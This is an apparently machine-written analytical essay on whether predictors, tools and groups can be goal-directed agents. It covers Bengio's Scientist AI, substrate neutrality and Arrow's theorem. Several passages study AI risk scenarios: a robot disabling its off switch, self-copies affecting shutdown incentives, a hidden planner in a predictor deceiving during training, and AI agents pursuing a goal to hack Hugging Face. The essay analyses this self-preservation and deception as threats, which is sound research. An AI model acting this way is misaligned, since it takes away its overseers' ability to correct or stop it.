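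A capable system must search, as he says, but a search need not involve any preference about the world outside it. *Two senses of "optimizer"* (2019) distinguishes a program that solves an optimisation problem from a system that pushes its surroundings in some direction. Suppose the forecaster's developers have a log of the door on 1,000 past evenings, and a training program adjusts the forecaster until its total loss on that log is as low as possible. This search hits a very small target, but the log is complete, so nothing that happens to the door tonight can change the loss. The search selects for accurate forecasts and gives no advantage to a forecaster that prefers the door locked.

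A comment on *Two senses of “optimizer”* suggests that the difference between the two senses may lie in what the optimiser knows. If someone encoded how the world works in a logical formula and gave it to an extremely powerful solver, the solver might look like a system that acts on its surroundings. But a solver that tries every combination and prints one that works does nothing to bring that combination about, no matter how fast it runs. Its output could still be dangerous if the formula describes a plan for making as many paperclips as possible and somebody follows the plan, but the goal would then have come from whoever wrote the formula.

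This separation fails if the score depends on what happens after the system answers. Suppose the caretaker reads the forecast every evening. If the forecast probability of a locked door is above 0.5, she takes it as a reminder and locks the door with probability 0.99. Otherwise she locks it with probability 0.3.

| Forecast of a locked door | Probability that she then locks it | Average loss in bits |
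|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.88 |

Either forecast is correct if she reads it. But if the developers keep whichever version of the forecaster does best on new evenings, they will end up with one that always forecasts 0.99 and so gets the door locked almost every night, even though nobody asked for that. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then makes sure of it by playing badly for Brazil.

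Yudkowsky's argument is therefore weak when applied to a search that uses fixed data and a fixed amount of computing power. It is stronger for a system that can run experiments, acquire more computers or influence the events it has to predict, since changing the world may be the easiest way to predict it well. Even with fixed data, training might produce a predictor that contains a planner with goals of its own. Training scores only the forecasts, so it may not remove such a planner, which could have reasons to forecast well during training.

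### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who founded the nonprofit LawZero, leads the most developed attempt to build a predictor without goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call their design *Scientist AI*. It has two parts. A world model proposes theories about what causes what, and gives each a probability based on the data and on how short the theory is. An inference machine then takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and estimates

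P(Y | X, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(Y | X, theory)

where the sum runs over the theories. Suppose one theory, with probability 0.8, is that the caretaker locks up on weekdays, and the other is that she locks up when it rains. On a dry Tuesday, the first gives a 0.9 chance of a locked door and the second gives 0.1. The answer is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. In practice, a neural network would approximate the sum.

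A language model first learns to predict what people write, which includes their lies and mistakes. Scientist AI would treat a piece of writing as an event that needs explaining. If the caretaker leaves a note claiming that the door is never locked, the data would record that she wrote this, and whether it is true would be part of the hidden state. She might have written it because the door is always open, or because she is tired of complaints. Users could then ask how likely the door is to be locked, not just what somebody would say about it. LawZero calls this treatment of the data *contextualization*, and expects it to stop the system from picking up human goals, such as self-preservation, by imitating human writing.

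Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI must have three things to pose the dangers they describe: intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goals. Their design keeps the intelligence, limits the system's actions to giving probabilities, and tries to exclude goals. By their definition, a system has a goal if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A classifier that learns only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but one whose designers give double weight to one category does. They propose several safeguards:

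- The developers fix the data and the training objective in advance, so nothing that happens after an answer can affect the score.
- Each question has one correct probability, which leaves the system no choice between equally good answers. A question with contradictory assumptions has no correct answer, so the developers have to exclude such questions.
- The system keeps no memory from one question to the next, which makes it harder to pursue a plan.
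- Users can ask what would happen if the answer had no influence on the world.

The last safeguard would solve the problem with the caretaker, but the forecast would then describe a world in which nobody acts on it. People usually want a forecast so that they can act on it.

Bengio and colleagues also expect theories with a hidden agenda to get little weight, because the agenda makes them longer. This argument is weaker if the system never considers the true theory, since a longer theory with an agenda might then fit the data best. They accept that this threat needs more research.

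### The 2026 safety case

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) developed these ideas into a formal argument. Its main requirement is *consequence-invariance*, meaning that training must never favour a predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. The predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. If several forecasts would each come true once people read them, as with the caretaker, a surrounding program chooses between them by a rule that people can inspect.

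The same program uses the predictor as a guardrail. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the predictor estimates a 55% probability. Before releasing this figure, the program uses the predictor to estimate the probability of harm with and without its release. If releasing it would add too much risk, the program withholds it.

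A predictor counts as dangerous if using it would raise the odds of some specified harm by more than a set amount, even with the guardrail in place. Bengio and colleagues prove that

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of possible untrained predictors with the same score on the training objective. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

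The theorem does not establish whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a dangerous predictor has to underestimate harm on many questions in a coordinated way, which is unlikely to happen by chance. This is plausible but hard to check, because so few untrained networks score well that nobody could collect a sample of them. They expect C to be modest because nothing in training rewards predictors for being dangerous. But training might favour networks that can plan, because planning helps them predict what people will do, and some of those networks might use the ability to deceive. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such accidental correlations are possible and suggest testing whether the features that training responds to also identify dangerous predictors.

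Their own toy example shows a gap in consequence-invariance. A number moves up or down at random, and forecasts about it influence which way it goes. A predictor that treats mirror-image futures alike can't steer the number towards 5, because it would have to steer equally towards −5. But it can steer the number towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

Bengio and colleagues state what contextualization must achieve but don't give a complete procedure for achieving it, and they concede that consequence-invariance is hard to verify from a system's behaviour. Their guarantee doesn't cover deliberate misuse or dangers that even a perfect reasoner couldn't infer from the data.

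*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about the 2025 design, objects that a system can't learn what causes what just by observing, because the same correlations can fit different causal explanations. This is a limit, but the data can include experiments that people have already run, and the system can suggest new ones for people to run. It will still learn more slowly than a system that can run experiments itself, because it has to wait for people to do them.

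### When the parts add up to an agent

An agent needs goals, an understanding of its situation, the ability to plan and a way to act. Different people or machines can supply these. A patient who follows a doctor's advice at home supplies the goal and the action, while the doctor supplies the diagnosis and the plan. People can also plan how to reach a goal they don't have, as homeowners do when they work out how a burglar would get in.

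In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) bases a forecast of advanced AI on this kind of division. He thinks that studies of superintelligence rely too much on an idealised model of a human decision-maker. In his alternative, *comprehensive AI services*, many systems each perform a bounded task, such as translating a document, designing a circuit or testing the design. Some services develop new services, so AI can improve AI without any one system having improvement as a long-term goal. The services can also provide agents, but progress doesn't depend on them. Drexler still takes the importance of concerns about agents for granted, according to a quotation in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*.

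Dividing the work among separate parts also doesn't guarantee that the whole system has no goal. Suppose a short program controls the chess robot and queries an honest predictor that has no goal in chess. The program requests the robot's probability of winning if it leaves its off switch alone and if it disables the switch. The predictor returns 0.74 and 0.9, both correct. The program picks the action with the higher probability and commands the robot's arm to disable the switch. The program, predictor and robot together are a built-in maximiser.

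Bengio and colleagues warn that users could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what would achieve some goal, acting on the answers and feeding back the results. Their 2026 safety case does not cover agents built around the predictor. A guardrail could block the command to the robot's arm, but only if its designers had counted interference with the switch as a harm, or the predictor forecast that the interference would lead to one.

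A question-answering AI becomes part of an agent once its answers lead to actions, the results shape the next questions, and the same goal guides each choice. A person in this loop makes a difference only if they understand the plans well enough to refuse some of them. One reader of Karnofsky's argument for tool AI parodied such a tool as a program that displays the message "press Enter for achieving peace". A user who always presses Enter delays the program's actions but has very little control over them.

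### Are tools competitive?

Many people will want to let the system act without waiting for approval, because waiting slows it down. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, argues that agents will also be more intelligent than tools, because a system that has learned to choose good actions can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run. The forecaster would learn about the caretaker faster if it could decide which doors to check.

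Karnofsky expected tools to be the normal form of advanced AI, since most software he knew could run that way. Yudkowsky replied that most software acts without waiting for a user's approval. For example, computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mixture and trading programs place orders within microseconds. He argued that people overlook this because they mostly notice the software they interact with directly.

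By 2026, people were using AI both for advice and to carry out tasks. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, writes that hundreds of millions of people turn to AI on personal matters such as therapy and how to treat others. In those conversations, the user still decides what to do. But in an April 2026 interview with Wiblin, Bengio agreed that the world is "demanding and building" agents with goals. Karnofsky was wrong to expect that developers would mostly stop at advice, though he was right that they can separate answering from acting, since the same language model can do either, depending on the software around it.

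LawZero has adapted its plans to this demand. It first wants to use its predictor as a guardrail for other companies' agents, which only requires estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm. Bengio told Wiblin that he was also extending the mathematics to an agentic Scientist AI, which would choose actions by using the predictor to estimate how likely each is to achieve the user's goal safely. When Wiblin asked why the leading companies weren't investing in the approach if it could make AI more capable, as Bengio believes, Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics and that competition keeps the companies focused on small changes to their current methods. Critics worry that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter, because LawZero had raised about $35 million and training a model to compete with the best would cost billions.

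## Why the agent need not be made of any particular material

A short program, an honest predictor and a mechanical arm can together make up a chess robot that disables its own off switch. If a clerk with a pencil took over from the program and followed the same rule, the robot would do the same thing, only more slowly. An agent's *substrate* is the physical material or organisation that realises it. *Substrate neutrality* is the claim that being a rational agent depends on what a system does, and not on what it is made of. Writers on AI risk rely on this claim whenever they move from a definition of rationality to a forecast about machines. Their reasoning has five steps:

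1. The model defines a rational agent by the roles it fills. The agent updates its beliefs on evidence, ranks outcomes and chooses the action with the highest expected utility.
2. Anything that fills these roles is therefore a rational agent.
3. More than one material can fill them.
4. The argument that such an agent will tend to protect itself and gather resources depends only on these roles and on the agent's goals and circumstances.
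5. So the argument applies to any system that fills the roles and has goals and circumstances of the right kind, whatever its material.

Levine's formulas support the first step because they contain states, observations, actions, probabilities and utilities, but not neurons or transistors. After a "locked" report, a chip, a set of gears and a clerk using them would all calculate that the delivery robot should take the long route.

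The second step follows from the first, but the third is a factual claim. People and computers both plan routes and play chess, so at least two materials can support some of an agent's abilities, but it doesn't follow that every material can. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth prefers to call computation "substrate flexible", because nobody could build a working computer out of cheese.

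The fourth step is the easiest to get wrong, because an agent's material can be part of its circumstances. The material can affect how fast the agent thinks, where it gets its energy and whether it can copy itself, all of which affect the best way to reach its goal.

### What the agent need not be

The agent need not be biological, so it need not have the motives that evolution gives to animals. Bostrom borrows Yudkowsky's example of old science-fiction magazine covers that showed insect-like aliens carrying off women. The artists apparently didn't ask why a giant insect would find a woman attractive. Bostrom thinks we could still guess some of a real alien's motives, because it would have evolved. It would probably care about food, injury and its offspring, and a member of a social species might also resent free-riders. An AI need not care about any of these things for their own sake.

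The psychologist Steven Pinker uses a similar point to argue that the fear of AI is misplaced. In a passage that MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) quotes, he says that stories of AI takeover project an alpha male's psychology onto intelligence. Natural selection produced the urge to dominate in one kind of primate, and he sees no reason to expect it in every intelligent system. MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky works, agrees that intelligence doesn't bring such an urge with it, but replies that competition for resources doesn't require one, since an invasive species can drive its rivals to extinction without hating them. Pinker's point also counts against his conclusion, because a machine that doesn't inherit our urge to dominate need not inherit our compassion either. Language models may pick up both from human writing, but this would be a result of their training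 rather than their material.

The agent also doesn't have to be a *whole brain emulation*, a computer simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to behave as that brain would. An emulation might inherit that person's motives, though Bostrom warns that errors in the copying or later enhancements could corrupt them. An AI that works in some other way gives us no human motives to start from. MIRI compares advanced AI to a jet or a rocket, which flies without being much like a bird. Someone who thinks brain emulation is impossible has reason to doubt one route to advanced AI, but the risk argument doesn't depend on that route.

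Omohundro says the agent need not even be a machine. He expects the same tendencies in animals, humans, corporations and political groups, if their goals are as simple as the chess robot's. Whether a firm or a state is really a single agent is a separate question. But if the argument covers humans, we can test it on them, and most people don't seize all the power they could. Omohundro explains that most people have much richer goals than the chess robot, including compassion, and live in societies that punish antisocial behaviour. This explanation is reasonable, but it means that his forecast depends heavily on an agent's goals and surroundings, and only partly on its rationality.

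### Functionalism and the intentional stance

Substrate neutrality comes from a theory about minds. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam argued that pain can't be identical to one kind of brain state, because an octopus can presumably feel pain although its nervous system is very unlike ours. Philosophers use the term *multiple realisability* for the possibility that different physical systems can have the same mental state. Putnam concluded that a mental state is defined by what causes it, what it causes and how it interacts with other mental states, a view known as *functionalism*. Seth explains in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that the organisation that matters to a functionalist includes the system's internal causal structure as well as its responses to inputs. *Computational functionalism* adds that this organisation is a computation, which a suitable computer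 could also carry out.

Substrate neutrality about agents is a weaker claim than functionalism about minds. Someone might believe that only animals can feel pain and still accept that a computer can plan a route. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) endorse the much stronger thesis that silicon processors running the right computation could be conscious. That thesis matters for how we should treat AI systems, but the switch-off calculation would give the same answer even if the thesis were false.

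The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a way of predicting what a system will do by treating it as having beliefs and goals, which he called the *intentional stance*. If you are playing against a chess computer, you could in principle predict its next move from the physics of its circuits or by working through its program, but you would run out of time. It is far easier to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and to ask what it should do. The method requires no information about what the system is made of, and Yudkowsky used it to predict that his friend would reach the airport.

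Levine applies the idea to current AI. He accepts that a calculator or compiler has no goals of its own, and that any goal belongs to its user. But when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took up a goal given to them by another AI agent, which was to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An investigator who looked only for a human operator's intention would not have found that goal.

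The intentional stance is easy to adopt, even towards a thermostat, so we need some way to tell when it is informative. Chai and Railton treat agency as a *functional kind*, a set of capacities that work together so that a system can accomplish tasks. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts up when the floor gets dusty has some of these capacities to a low degree. A speck of dust drifting through the same room has none, even if it happens to follow the same path. The two differ in what they would do if things changed. If someone moved the sofa, the vacuum cleaner would go around it and still clean the floor, while the speck would just end up somewhere else.

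### Does a rock run every program?

Putnam later turned against functionalism, and in 1988 he published an argument that also threatens substrate neutrality. He claimed to prove that every ordinary physical object runs every program of a certain simple kind. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), the philosopher David Chalmers reconstructs the proof and answers it.

Putnam considers a program that only alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock observed from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation and gravity from the rock's surroundings keep changing it slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Putnam divides the rock's history over these seven minutes into seven states and labels them.

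| Minute starting at | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the rock | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Putnam's label | a | b | a | b | a | b | a |
| State of the program | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

Here "a" means "in state 1, 3, 5 or 7" and "b" means "in state 2, 4 or 6". Under these labels, the rock alternates exactly as the program does. Similar labels exist for any other program that takes no input. John Searle, another philosopher, similarly claimed that his wall could count as running the word processor WordStar. If anything can run any program under some labelling, a rock could just as well run the chess robot's planner, and it would be pointless to say that an AI is an agent because of the program it runs.

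Chalmers replies that Putnam has matched only a single run of the program. To run a program, an object must also make the right transition from every state of the program, including states that don't come up in that run. The rock doesn't meet this condition, because a slightly different breeze at 12:03 could have put it in a state that has no label.

Chalmers himself points out that this reply is not quite enough. He proves that, even by his stricter standard, an object runs every program that takes no input if it contains a clock, which goes through its states reliably, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. The dial's other settings provide states to match the parts of the program that a given run doesn't reach. He concludes that such programs are too simple to describe a mind, because each follows a fixed sequence of states from wherever it starts.

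Programs that take inputs can branch. The delivery robot takes the long route if the corridor is dark and the short route if it is lit. Relabelling a rock's states can't make it do one thing in the dark and another in the light. This resolves much of the problem for agents, because a policy specifies what the agent would do after every history of observations, including histories that never occur. A rock therefore can't qualify as an as-if maximiser of the relevant kind through clever labelling alone.

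It is harder to say when a system is a built-in maximiser. Putnam's fallback claim was that any system with the right responses to inputs runs every program with those responses. Chalmers gives the example of two seemingly different programs that print 0 whatever number they receive. One does nothing else, while the other first works out whether the number is prime. If a machine running the simple program also has a dial and records all its inputs, we can label each possible record with the state that the prime-checker would have reached. The machine then meets the formal conditions for running both programs. In the same way, someone could "find" an expected-utility calculation in a delivery robot that only follows a fixed rule.

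Chalmers's remedy is to describe a program's state as a combination of many parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the machine and change in the right way in response to the others. To fake this, every region would have to keep a record of what all the regions had done. A fake with three parts would triple in size at every step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10^47 times its original size. A real computer doesn't need to grow, because its parts interact as the program requires.

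Chalmers admits that his definition still allows impossibly large fakes and may exclude some real computers that move data around in memory. But under it, whether a robot contains a planner is a factual question, which an engineer could investigate by changing one part and seeing what happens to the rest.

*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's result. It argues that over a limited period, every object goes through the same sequence of states as a program does on one particular run. If a computer were conscious just because it went through those states, a rock would be conscious too. Chalmers would say that the rock lacks the right responses to other inputs, but it would be odd if inputs a system never receives could affect what it feels. Chalmers mentions a similar puzzle from the philosopher Tim Maudlin, who asked whether blocking a connection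 that isn't in use could take away an experience.

Connections that aren't in use matter a great deal for agency, whether or not they matter for consciousness. A chess robot might play for years before anyone reaches for its off switch. The circuits that would respond may be idle the whole time, yet they determine whether the robot will let itself be switched off.

One object can also run several programs at once. The philosopher Oron Shagrir considers this a problem for computational theories of mind, because a single system might then have several minds. Chalmers accepts that a powerful computer running two AI programs would probably have two minds. The idea that one system can contain several agents is less puzzling, since one server can run two trading programs with opposite aims. A forecaster would have to consider each program's goals separately, even though cutting the power would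 stop both.

### What the material still changes

Substrate neutrality doesn't imply that agents made of different materials are equally fast, cheap or easy to copy. A very fast machine could compute the exact ten-step plan in 17 minutes. A clerk following the same rule at one calculation a second would take more than 2,000 times the age of the universe, far too long to use the plan to deliver a parcel.

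Speed can also turn a small mistake into a large one. MIRI describes how faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital made millions of trades in 45 minutes in 2012 and lost the firm $440 million. A human trader could have misunderstood an instruction in the same way, but somebody would probably have noticed after far fewer trades.

Copying affects the switch-off argument because a program with copies loses little when one of them stops. Suppose the chess robot in the switch-off calculation has a copy on another computer that would take over the match and win with probability 0.8, and the other numbers stay the same.

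| | No copy | A copy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning if switched off | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Expected utility of accepting the risk | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Most it would give up to disable the switch | 0.16 | 0.02 |

The robot with a copy has little reason to protect its switch, but a robot without a copy would give up as much as 0.14 to make one, the difference between 0.88 and 0.74. An AI that lets people switch it off may therefore be indifferent to its goal, or may have arranged for something else to pursue it. An AI with copies would still have reason to resist if the operators planned to delete every copy or change the goal in all of them. Bostrom suggests that if agents that copy themselves also swap memories and skills, their final goals may be a better way to tell them apart than their bodies or personalities.

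Copying also creates problems that don't arise with human agents. Bostrom and Shulman note that if someone could mass-produce digital minds that reliably supported a cause, a society that gave each mind a vote would have to regulate their production or change its voting system. Digital minds would also be tempting targets, because an invader who hacks or replaces a digital population can keep the hardware and take over its output, whereas massacring a human population destroys much of what it produces.

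Brains and computers also differ in their energy use. Seth argues that digital computers use a lot of energy to keep software separate from hardware, because they must constantly make sure that every 1 stays a 1 and every 0 stays a 0. Brains have no such sharp separation. If AI needs far more power than a brain to do the same work, fewer AI agents will run, and people can stop them by cutting the power. But an AI that needs a lot of power also has a stronger reason to secure it. Energy use affects how dangerous AI agents are likely to be and how soon, but needing a lot of energy doesn't prevent a computer from being an agent.

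Substrate neutrality supports the claim that a computer could be a rational agent. The case for AI risk also includes the claim that such an agent might be more dangerous than a human with the same goals. This second claim depends on what computers in particular can do, so it needs its own evidence.

### Consciousness, understanding and goal-directed behaviour

Critics who say that a computer can't really be an agent may mean that it would have no experiences, that it would understand nothing, or that it couldn't pursue goals effectively. Only the third objection would count against the risk argument, which depends only on effective pursuit of goals.

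Searle's best-known argument is about understanding. In Scientific American in January 1990, he imagined sitting in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols, which he can't read, and a rule book for manipulating them. People outside hand in more symbols, and he follows the rules and hands some back. He doesn't know that the symbols he receives are questions and the ones he returns are answers, as good as a native speaker's. Searle says he still understands no Chinese, and concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding. Chalmers replies that the symbols and rules form a second system, separate from Searle's own mind, and that this system may have a mind of its own.

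The risk argument doesn't depend on whether anything in Searle's Chinese room understands Chinese. Searle stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. If the people outside asked how to stop someone from turning off a machine, the reply would be just as useful whether or not anything in the room understood it.

In his 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Searle wrote that computers have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", and that without consciousness a machine can't have a real malicious motive. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, answers that Searle has this backwards, because the danger lies in what an AI does. A self-driving car can kill a pedestrian without any motive. Searle himself grants, in a passage Hibbard quotes, that for flying planes or winning at chess it doesn't matter whether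 the computer is conscious.

Searle's objection fails because an AI can be dangerous without malice, as the chess robot would be. In a reply that MIRI quotes, Stuart Russell likewise says that the concern is a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions, not "spooky emergent consciousness". MIRI adds that we can predict how a bear will behave without knowing whether it is conscious. Bostrom calls his definition of superintelligence "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience. He also allows that a powerful system might be so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to a human belief or desire.

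Consciousness could still matter indirectly. MIRI concedes that an AI might need something like human consciousness to plan, or to model other minds, as well as we do. If so, an unconscious AI would be less capable and therefore less dangerous. This objection concerns goal-directed behaviour, but Searle doesn't make it, and nobody understands consciousness well enough to say which tasks require it.

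Seth's *biological naturalism* is the view that only living things can be conscious, though not all of them need be. He holds this view partly because what a brain does is difficult, and probably impossible, to separate from what it is. For example, some neurons apparently fire to clear waste products from their own metabolism. A silicon part that replaced such a neuron perfectly would need a metabolism too. Seth therefore rejects the thought experiment in which surgeons replace a brain with silicon, one neuron at a time, without changing how it works.

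Two commentaries dispute Seth's conclusion. Kleiner's *Defining Biological Naturalism* argues that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. *Diverse Intelligence* points to hybrids of evolved and engineered materials, and doubts that anyone can set convincing limits on what could be conscious.

But Seth says explicitly that his subject is consciousness. He defines intelligence by what a system can do, and thinks current AI arguably has some. Someone could accept everything he says and still worry about the chess robot. His point about neurons makes whole brain emulation look harder, but an AI planner need not copy a brain.

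A simulated planner really plans. If a simulated chess player works out a winning move, someone can play that move on a real board and win. People who doubt that AI can be conscious often say that a simulated hurricane doesn't get anyone wet, and a comment under the forum post *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* answers that a simulated calculator really does add. Planning is like adding in this respect, even if consciousness is more like the hurricane.

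The biologist Johannes Jaeger raises an objection that does concern goal-directed behaviour. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2024), he argues, much as Bruiger does, that only living systems are proper agents, because they maintain themselves and so can set their own goals, while an algorithm's goals come from outside. But where a goal comes from doesn't determine how effectively an agent pursues it. A courier who delivers parcels only because her employer told her to can still plan her route and get around a locked door.

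Jaeger also argues that algorithms operate in a "small world" of well-defined problems, whereas organisms have to cope with a large world in which most problems are ill-defined. This objection is stronger, because a system that failed whenever a problem was unclear would be easy to contain. But the evidence is turning against it, at least for some kinds of work. Levine reports that by May 2026, AI systems could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person sixteen hours. Software tasks are better defined than most of life, so this doesn't refute Jaeger, but it shows that algorithms can handle more than small puzzles.

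Some people who work on AI safety have discussed another objection, about self-preservation. Suppose aliens scan you and your bedroom while you are in bed, and run a perfect simulation of both on a computer. When the simulated you feels hot, it throws off a simulated blanket. If the computer overheats, the simulated you will do nothing, even though its survival depends on the computer, because it doesn't know the computer exists. On this view, being able to run on any computer also makes it hard for an AI to look after the particular computer it depends on, so AI systems may be bad at defending themselves.

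This objection matters to the risk argument, which assumes that the agent can predict what will happen if people switch it off. An AI with no accurate picture of its own hardware might plan well within its task but never protect its power supply. The obvious remedy is to tell the simulated person about the computer, or to give it a thermometer. Those who raise the objection accept that this could work but expect it to be difficult. Humans can have the same problem. A woman with a pacemaker can't feel its battery running down, but she will have it replaced once her doctor tells her.

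## Firms, states and other agents made of many members

Omohundro extends his forecast about the chess robot to corporations and political groups. These are a harder case than machines made of chips or gears, because their parts are people with their own beliefs and goals. Anyone who applies the rational-agent model to a firm needs a reason to treat it as one agent rather than as a group of employees.

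In slides on cooperation, Omohundro describes a beehive as an organism. A bee can't survive alone, but a colony keeps its hive at a steady temperature by shivering when it is too cold and spreading water when it is too warm. He adds that every level of organisation needs some mechanism to make its parts cooperate, such as the immune system that deals with cancer in a body, or the police and courts that deal with criminals in a society.

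Armstrong treats committees, institutions and corporations the same way he treats humans and machines, as long as they act like agents. By his test for goals, a parcel company aims at profit if it keeps finding ways to make money after its founder retires, its largest customer leaves and the price of fuel doubles. Its employees need not share that aim. Armstrong points out that people will do extreme things for a salary, from writing press releases they disagree with to organising the logistics of genocide.

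### What makes a group an agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have worked out what it takes for a group to be an agent in its own right. As List explains in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. A firm's forecasts and accounts could represent how things are, and its targets how it would like them to be, while its staff carry out its decisions.

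List argues that some groups are literally agents because social scientists can't explain their behaviour without treating them as agents. Economists model the firm as a rational agent, and students of the Cold War often model the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a game. List suggests that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's picture of a self-interested maximiser better than any human does. He doesn't count every group as an agent. Treating the pedestrians on a street as one agent explains nothing, and when workers go on strike together, each worker still decides individually.

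This argument is only as strong as the explanations it relies on. If bargaining between ministries explains a state's foreign policy better than a single national goal does, we have less reason to call the state an agent. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts List and Pettit's view with a rival account of what people do together, based on the work of the psychologist Michael Tomasello, in which individuals synchronise their intentions. A forecaster needs to know whether a group's choices will stay consistent enough to predict, but doesn't have to settle whether groups really exist.

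If a group's beliefs are whatever most of its members believe, they can be inconsistent. Suppose the parcel company's three directors agree that it should replace its robots if, and only if, the current ones are unreliable, a better model exists and the company can afford it. Each director doubts a different one of these conditions and accepts the other two. Most of the directors then accept each condition, but none of them thinks the company should replace its robots.

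| | Unreliable? | Better model? | Affordable? | Replace them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Director 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on all four questions, the company accepts every reason for replacing the robots but rejects the conclusion. The board can avoid this inconsistency by voting only on the reasons and drawing the conclusion from them, but the company will then replace the robots even though every director thinks it shouldn't. List mentions this possibility as an extreme case. The members' opinions still determine what the group concludes, but the group's view on one question can depend on the members' views on other questions.

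### The voting cycle

Preferences cause a similar problem. Suppose three directors have to choose between three sites for a new depot.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | A | B | C |
| Director 2 | B | C | A |
| Director 3 | C | A | B |

Directors 1 and 3 prefer A to B, directors 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and directors 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The board therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one, even though each director's ranking is consistent. The French mathematician Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. These cyclic preferences would make the board easy to exploit with a money pump.

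A cycle in the board's majority preferences also gives power to whoever sets the agenda, here the chair. If the board compares A with B first and then compares the winner with C, it chooses C. Starting with B and C leads to A, and starting with C and A leads to B. An observer who saw only the final choice would learn more about the chair's preferences than about the board's.

Cycles needn't be common. Three voters can rank three options in 216 combinations, and only 12 of these produce a cycle. List explains in *Social Choice Theory* that if all combinations are equally likely, cycles become more likely as the number of voters and options grows, but that even small systematic departures from equal likelihood can make them much rarer. If the options lie along a line, such as low, medium and high budgets, and each member likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, majority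 voting can't produce a cycle. With an odd number of members, the median member's favourite wins. Discussion may help by getting people to see the options along one such line, and List cites some experimental evidence for this.

A better voting system can't remove the problem altogether. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem*, Condorcet's paradox is not an isolated fault of one voting method. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule for combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

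- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a complete and transitive group ranking.
- If every member prefers X to Y, so does the group.
- The group's preference between X and Y depends only on how members rank those two.
- No single member's preferences always decide the matter.

Majority voting meets every condition except the second.

### Unanimity leaves gaps

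The board could adopt the rule that it prefers one site to another only if all three directors do. This rule cannot produce a cycle. If every director prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then every director prefers X to Z, because each director's own preferences are transitive.

But the directors disagree about every pair of sites, so the board now has no preference between any of them. Its preferences are incomplete, like those of the person with the egg and the album. Even if the owner of site A offered a small discount that all three directors welcomed, director 2 would still prefer B, so the board would still have no preference between A and B.

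A board that needs unanimity tends to keep whatever it already has, since any director can block a change. Treating each gap in its preferences as a tie doesn't help much, because the board would then count A as tied with B, and B as tied with discounted A, while preferring discounted A to A. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that if a group's preferences are complete and its strict preferences are transitive, but its ties need not be transitive, any rule that meets Arrow's other conditions gives power to an oligarchy. An oligarchy is a set of members who can decide any question if they agree, and who can each prevent the group from strictly preferring an option they rank lower.

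### What coherence costs

Real organisations usually restore coherence by giving up one of Arrow's other conditions.

A chief executive with full control makes the firm's preferences as consistent as her own, but nobody else's preferences count. The firm's goals may also change when she leaves, which would make its behaviour over decades harder to predict.

A profit target instead fixes the ranking of options before anyone votes. List calls such a ranking "imposed", and shows that it violates only the condition about unanimous preferences. Suppose one depot would earn £10 million and pollute a river, and another would earn £9 million and leave the river clean. If every director prefers the second, a board bound strictly by the target will still choose the first. A profit target comes closer than the other ways of making a firm coherent to giving it a utility function, and it is the only one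 that lets the firm act against the wishes of everyone in it. Real directors can usually relax the target, but they may lose their jobs if they do.

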